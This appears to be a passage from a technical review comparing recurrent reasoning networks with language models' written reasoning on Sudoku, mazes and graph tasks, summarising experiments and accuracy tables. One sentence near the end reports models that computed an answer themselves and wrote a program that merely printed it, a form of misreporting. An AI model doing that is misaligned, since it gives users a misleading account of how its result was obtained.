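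In the solved puzzles, longer traces had more checking for each claim that led to the solution (correlation 0.53). Length had almost no correlation with how directly the model's claims led to the answer. Failed traces contained more claims, and their first error came earlier. An early mistake seems to lead to a long series of side branches and corrections, which fits the harm a wrong first move did in the Bridges experiment.

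The correlations do not show that checking wastes tokens. Harder puzzles may require more checking, and a model has to check its work to find its mistakes. The graphs are also imperfect because language models extracted the claims and links. Berdoz and colleagues inspected 200 of the extracted deductions by hand and found that 75.5% were correct in every detail.

### The dispute over output limits

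In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle whose size they could increase step by step. Accuracy dropped abruptly beyond a certain size, and near that point the models began to write less. Critics objected that some of the puzzles required answers too long for the models to write out, so the failures could reflect a limit on output rather than on reasoning.

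One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If a model uses ten tokens to write each move, 13 disks require about 82,000 tokens and 14 require about 164,000. Under a limit of 100,000 tokens, a model that applied the method perfectly would score 100% at 13 disks and 0% at 14.

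The objection does not explain all of the results. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models in the 2025 study cut back their reasoning even when they had plenty of tokens left, so the token limit did not cause them to stop early in those cases.

But an abrupt drop is weak evidence that a model lacks a real method. Utsho and colleagues expect genuine algorithmic reasoning to decline gradually as a puzzle grows, yet their formula for the Tower of Hanoi predicts a steep fall. A model that always used the same method, with a constant error rate of one in 1,000 moves, would solve the puzzle 88% of the time with seven disks, 36% with ten and less than 2% with 12.

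A Sudoku answer is only 81 digits long, so it always fits within the token limit. The limit restricts the search that comes before the answer, as it did on the 14 puzzles where Claude Opus 5.5 ran out of tokens.

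## What comparisons between the two approaches can show

In October 2026 the best deployed language model solved 68% of the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles it attempted, while TRM solves about 87% of the test set. The two systems also differ in training, input and size, so the gap doesn't show how much better a hidden state is than written text. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) lists recurrent networks and language models in the same table, but calls the language models' scores "reference points rather than controlled baselines".

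### What changes at once

At least six things change when a recurrent solver is compared with a general language model:

| Difference | Which approach it favours | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the puzzle | Recurrent solver | Train the language model on the same puzzles |
| Altered copies of the training puzzles | Recurrent solver | Give the copies to both or to neither |
| Input format | Usually the recurrent solver | Give the language model one token per cell, with coordinates |
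| Output rule | Recurrent solver, especially on mazes | Accept every correct answer and count format errors separately |
| Compute | Language model, unless a limit cuts it off | Report accuracy at several amounts of computation |
| Range of tasks | Language model, although the score ignores it | Train one recurrent solver on many kinds of puzzle |

A recurrent solver trains on puzzles from the same collection as the test set, so it learns both the rules and what these puzzles tend to look like. A language model has probably trained on a lot of text about Sudoku but may have seen few grids this hard. Training it on the same puzzles removes that difference, but the researchers must then decide what output it should learn to produce. Davis and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model to write only answers, so its score of 0% doesn't measure how well it could solve the puzzles with written reasoning.

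Training on altered copies of Sudoku puzzles teaches a network that the digits are interchangeable. HRM's maze training used no altered copies, so in this respect its maze score allows a cleaner comparison with chain-of-thought models.

The input includes the instructions as well as the puzzle. *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025) reports tests in which language models were instructed to use human techniques and not to simulate backtracking. GPT-4o filled 45% of the cells correctly but completed none of 1,000 Sudokus. Because the instructions ruled out backtracking, this result doesn't show how well the model can search. Davis and colleagues gave the deployed models ordinary Sudokus as nine lines of digits, but their snowflake prompt listed every group of cells whose digits had to differ. That list may have contributed to the near-perfect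 snowflake scores, although those puzzles also need much less search.

A recurrent solver cannot return a maze row with 29 cells instead of 30, because its output has a fixed shape. It can also learn which of many shortest paths the dataset tends to store, which a language model cannot determine. Sudokus with several solutions cause the same problem. In *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, the success rate on one set of hard Sudokus was 34% when any valid grid counted as correct and 6.2% when only the stored grid did.

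A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token. A model with 10 billion parameters that wrote 30,000 tokens would use about 600 trillion operations, around 1,500 times as many as TRM uses on a Sudoku. A token limit can still stop the language model partway through a search, as a limit of 16 segments can stop TRM.

The difference in the range of tasks is the hardest to remove. A network trained only on Sudoku cannot attempt a maze or read a new rule, so researchers cannot test it on the other tasks that a language model can attempt. On the first version of ARC-AGI, where every task has its own rule, *Generative Recursive Reasoning* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 75.0%, far ahead of every recurrent network in its comparison.

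### HRM and language models on 100 Nikoli puzzles

In March 2026, Karasawa and Ichikawa (2026), in *HRMモデルの Sudoku-Benchへの適用* ("Applying the HRM model to Sudoku-Bench"), gave HRM and three language models the same 100 handmade Sudokus from Nikoli. They used the released HRM, which had trained on 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. The language models either returned the whole grid at once or placed one digit per turn until their first mistake:

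| Model | Solved, whole grid at once | Solved, one digit per turn | Average correct digits before a mistake or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 98% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1% | 2.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 4% | 4.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 0% | 0.60 |

HRM solved 98% of the Nikoli puzzles, compared with the 55.08% that Karasawa and Ichikawa measured on Sudoku-Extreme. The two sets have almost the same average number of blank cells, about 56, but HRM needed an average of 3.3 segments for the Nikoli puzzles it solved, compared with 5.6 in a sample from Sudoku-Extreme. On the two Nikoli puzzles it failed, the number of correct cells kept moving between 46 and 63. The 98% is good evidence that HRM can solve Sudokus from a new source, but these puzzles need far less search than those in Sudoku-Extreme.

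Karasawa and Ichikawa tested the language models under tighter conditions than those of October 2026. They limited output to 8,192 tokens and turned on extended thinking only for Gemini. Gemini ran out of tokens on most whole-grid attempts and solved none. When they removed the limit, it solved two.

The limit is less likely to explain the failures in the other format, because finding a single digit should take much less text than solving the whole grid. All three models still went wrong after fewer than five digits on average, so they were probably making poor deductions as well as reaching the limit. Karasawa and Ichikawa acknowledge that only HRM had specialised training, so the experiment does not control for the most important difference between HRM and the language models.

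### Coconut: training one model both ways

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed that difference by training the same pretrained model, GPT-2, to reason either in words or in hidden vectors. Their method, Coconut, produces the chains of continuous thought described earlier by feeding the model's last hidden vector back in as its next input.

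The test was ProsQA, a graph search task written as sentences. A short question might be: "Every lorp is a wug. Every lorp is a dax. Every wug is a blick. Rex is a lorp. Is Rex a blick or a gorp?" The model has to find a chain of statements that leads from Rex to one of the two options. Real ProsQA questions contain many more dead ends.

Coconut's training begins with written chains. The researchers then replace the first written step with a hidden vector, later the first two steps, and so on until no written steps remain. They also tried the same stages with the steps simply deleted, or with a fixed filler token in place of each hidden vector. The filler gives the model extra positions to compute with, but carries nothing forward from the previous thought. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems:

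| Training | ProsQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Answers only | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| Coconut | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Coconut without the gradual stages | 76.1% | 14.4% |
| Gradual stages, steps deleted | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Gradual stages, filler tokens | 96.6% | 24.1% |

Coconut beat the written chain by 19.5 points on ProsQA, but deleting the written steps in stages during training, without adding hidden thoughts, produced 18 points of the same gain. The gradual training therefore seems to explain nearly all of Coconut's advantage on this task, so the gap is weak evidence that text is a bad medium for search. On math problems, hidden thoughts scored 10 points higher than filler tokens, but written reasoning scored higher still.

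The written chain was also a poor test of written search, because the model had to choose the first step of the correct path before writing anything that could help it choose, as in Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-star task. A fairer version would record the dead ends too, as the A\* traces do.

### Removing and swapping the thoughts

Later experiments confirmed that models trained with Coconut often perform about as well without their latent thoughts. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed the thoughts from four pretrained models that had learned ProsQA with Coconut, accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. Coconut's lead over written chains of thought also shrank in a larger model, from 99.0% versus 85.3% accuracy with GPT-2 to 100.0% versus 98.3% with a model of 1.7 billion parameters.

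The thoughts mattered much more in small models that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained from scratch on a simpler version of the task. Without the thoughts, a two-layer model's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%. A pretrained model may already be able to find the answer in one pass, in which case training does little to make it use the thoughts.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, swapped thoughts between multiple-choice exam questions. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, swapping written chains changed 52.8% of the answers, while swapping hidden thoughts changed 17.9%. Accuracy with swapped hidden thoughts stayed at about 61%. But exam questions don't require a search through a graph, so hidden thoughts that don't help there could still help on a maze.

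More thoughts do not necessarily help either. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports that Coconut scored 32.65% on math word problems whether it used six thoughts or 21. Hao and colleagues, however, had found steady gains when they increased the number of thoughts per written step from zero to two.

### Experiments on small models with the same data

*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a graph task that a model cannot solve by looking at the candidate answers alone. Each problem has two trees of 20 nodes with the same shape but different labels. The input contains the connections in random order, a starting node and two candidates, one from the same position in each tree. The model must pick the candidate that can be reached from the starting node, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

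They trained a two-layer network with 15 million parameters on 100,000 of these graphs in several ways:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 48.3% |
| Written shortest path | 63.5% |
| Hidden thoughts, full difficulty from the start | 47.8% |
| Gradually harder problems, no thoughts | 49.0% |
| Coconut, fixed schedule | 97.6% |
| Coconut, moving on after each stage is learned | 99.9% |
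| Hidden thoughts and gradually harder problems, answers only | 99.9% |

The network in the last row started with short paths and received one more thought at each stage, but training did not specify what the thoughts should contain. Unlike in the ProsQA experiment, gradual training was not enough without the thoughts. When Gatmiry and colleagues replaced early thoughts with noise and let the errors carry into later thoughts, accuracy collapsed. It recovered when they restored the original last thought just before the answer, so this vector held everything the network needed to answer.

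This result is much better evidence than ProsQA that hidden thoughts can carry out a search. It is weaker evidence against written chain-of-thought, because the written version again had to produce the shortest path and was not trained on gradually harder problems.

Xu and Sato made a closer comparison by training the written-chain models on steps from explicit algorithms. Besides the connectivity task described earlier, they tested arithmetic expressions and edit distance, the smallest cost of changing one string into another, which can be rewritten as a shortest-path problem:

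| Task | Looped transformer | Written chain |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 99.4% with 4 loops | 82.5% with 64 steps |
| Edit distance | 90.7% with 8 loops | 94.8% with 64 steps |

The written chain was more accurate on edit distance, but it used eight times as many sequential steps. Neither task requires guesses that might have to be undone, so the results apply more directly to mazes than to hard Sudokus.

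Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, made the middle 12 layers of a pretrained model with about 500 million parameters repeat. The task was to take a scrambled list, such as "Ann passes to Bo, Bo passes to Cy", and follow a given number of links. The looped model learned to follow one link per pass, at first with the correct name as the target for every pass. Another copy of the model learned to write the names out.

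Overall, the looped model solved 84% of the problems and the writing model 72%. On chains of more than ten links, the looped model solved 53% and the writing model 2.5%. The looped model also answered 7.6 times faster. However, Shapiro set the number of passes for each problem, so only the writing model had to decide when to stop. The task also has no branches, so it doesn't require the kind of search that a maze or Sudoku does.

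### Adding loops to larger models

Looped models can also write out their solutions. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) compares them with ordinary language models that do the same, using the Sudoku data from Shah's work. In this comparison, looping mainly reduced the number of parameters needed and had little effect on accuracy. The ordinary model solved 85.8% of the puzzles, while looped models solved 84.5% with about a quarter of the parameters and 86.0% with about half.

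Looping made a larger difference in an image model that draws the route through a maze. *LoopFit* (2026) compares two versions that started from the same pretrained model, trained on the same 30,000 mazes and used about the same training compute. On 384 mazes with long paths, the version that ran its layers once per drawing step solved 164, and the version that ran them four times solved 293. This is a well-controlled test of looping, but neither version writes a chain of thought.

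Some large language models also have recurrent depth, meaning that they repeat some of their layers before producing each token. *Scheduling Recursive Reasoning in Looped Transformers* (2026) tests three such models, Ouro-1.4B, Ouro-2.6B and Huginn, but only on general knowledge, common sense and math. It uses TRM for Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard, so its results don't show whether recurrent depth would help a general language model with these puzzles. On math word problems, *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that a looped model matched written reasoning and that its reasoning took 6.9 times less time.

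Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Hard, Not Too Easy*, came closer to a direct test by attaching a separate recurrent network to a pretrained language model. The language model reads the puzzle once, and the recurrent network then revises the answer repeatedly. Their full method, FOCUS, also trains the network from partly solved boards that it can already improve at a useful rate. With a Qwen model of 1.7 billion parameters, they measured:

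| Method | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to write the answer directly | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| One revision | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Repeated revisions, training on the final answer | 7.2% | 86.0% |
| FOCUS | 64.4% | 91.1% |

Repeated revision clearly helped, but the language model may have contributed little. Replacing it with an 8-billion-parameter model changed the Sudoku score by only 0.3 points and lowered the maze score. Training also used a TRM's predictions as extra targets, and the original TRM solved 87.4% of Sudoku-Extreme without a language model. To measure what the language model adds, researchers would have to compare the same recurrent network with and without it.

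Chen, Lu and colleagues then switched off the recurrent network and tested whether puzzle training had improved the language models in general. The smallest Qwen model's score at predicting the output of short programs rose from 50.75% to 55.38%. But the two larger Qwen models' average score on four math and code tests fell slightly after Sudoku training. The experiments used only one random seed, so they are weak evidence that puzzle practice carries over to other reasoning.

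### Is text the problem?

Critics of text as a medium for search reasonably point out that a wrong step stays in the context. Hao and colleagues add that the model spends nearly the same computation on every word in a chain, though most words only keep the text fluent and a few involve difficult decisions. Xu and Sato's experiments support the narrower claim that reasoning in hidden states takes fewer sequential steps than reasoning in text.

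The strongest evidence that text is nevertheless usable comes from Brösamle and Eckstein's transformers, which solved nearly all of Sudoku-Extreme by writing out a search, though they needed many examples and tokens. How a model uses text can also matter more than whether it uses text. In *Hierarchical Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a token-by-token model solved 9.73% of easier Sudokus without a suitable cell order and 87.18% with one. On the harder set, the model with a suitable order solved 32.57%, while a much smaller diffusion model that combines tokens with continuous vectors solved 72.41%. Those two models differ in training as well as in their use of continuous vectors, so the gap between them is harder to interpret than the effect of cell order.

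Others argue that the famous comparisons are mainly between specialized and general models, which explains why a small network with no language can beat a model that can discuss almost any subject. CRAM strengthens the argument, since it solved the same Sudokus with a few thousand learned costs and no deep network. The language models of October 2026 solved many of these puzzles without tools, although *Generative Recursive Reasoning* had taken earlier models' scores of 0% as a sign that general training does not transfer to such puzzles.

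The specialist argument does not explain the results of Xu and Sato or Shapiro, where both models were trained on the task and the looped one still needed fewer steps or handled longer chains. Those tasks were much simpler than Sudoku-Extreme, however. A direct test would train a looped network and a chain-of-thought network of the same size on the same 1,000 Sudokus and altered copies, then compare their accuracy at equal compute. The chain-of-thought network would learn from search traces, which contain far more information than answers, so the test should also include a looped network trained on the intermediate boards. Otherwise, a win for the chain-of-thought network might be due to its more informative training data.

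### Letting the model write a program

A language model with access to a computer can write a Sudoku's rules and clues as constraints and pass them to a solver instead of searching for the solution itself. *SATURN* (2025) reports that one such program solved 1,000 logic problems, each a list of conditions on true-or-false values, in 0.14 seconds.

Models can still make mistakes when writing the program. In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) tested six language models on three kinds of scheduling problem and a logic-grid puzzle, with 100 examples of each. The models either solved a problem in text or wrote a program to solve it, using ordinary Python or the Z3 constraint solver. If a program crashed or found no solution, the model could revise it up to five times.

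Writing a program gave worse results than solving the problem directly in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and task. Most of the errors in meaning that Amonkar and colleagues examined came from stating a constraint wrongly, such as giving a meeting time as 9:16 instead of 9:18. A solver cannot detect such a mistake, so it returns a correct solution to the wrong problem. In some cases the model worked out an answer itself and wrote a program that only printed it.

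These results probably understate how well the method would work on ordinary Sudoku. Every 9×9 puzzle has the same 27 groups of cells whose digits must differ, so the model can reuse one program and change only the clues. The solver would do the searching, so a high score would show that the model can state the rules and copy the grid correctly. Karasawa and Ichikawa left tools out of their test for this reason. A solver is the obvious choice for a user who only wants the solution. With the variants in Sudoku-Bench, writing the constraints can be the hard part, and a recurrent model trained on ordinary Sudokus cannot read the extra rules.
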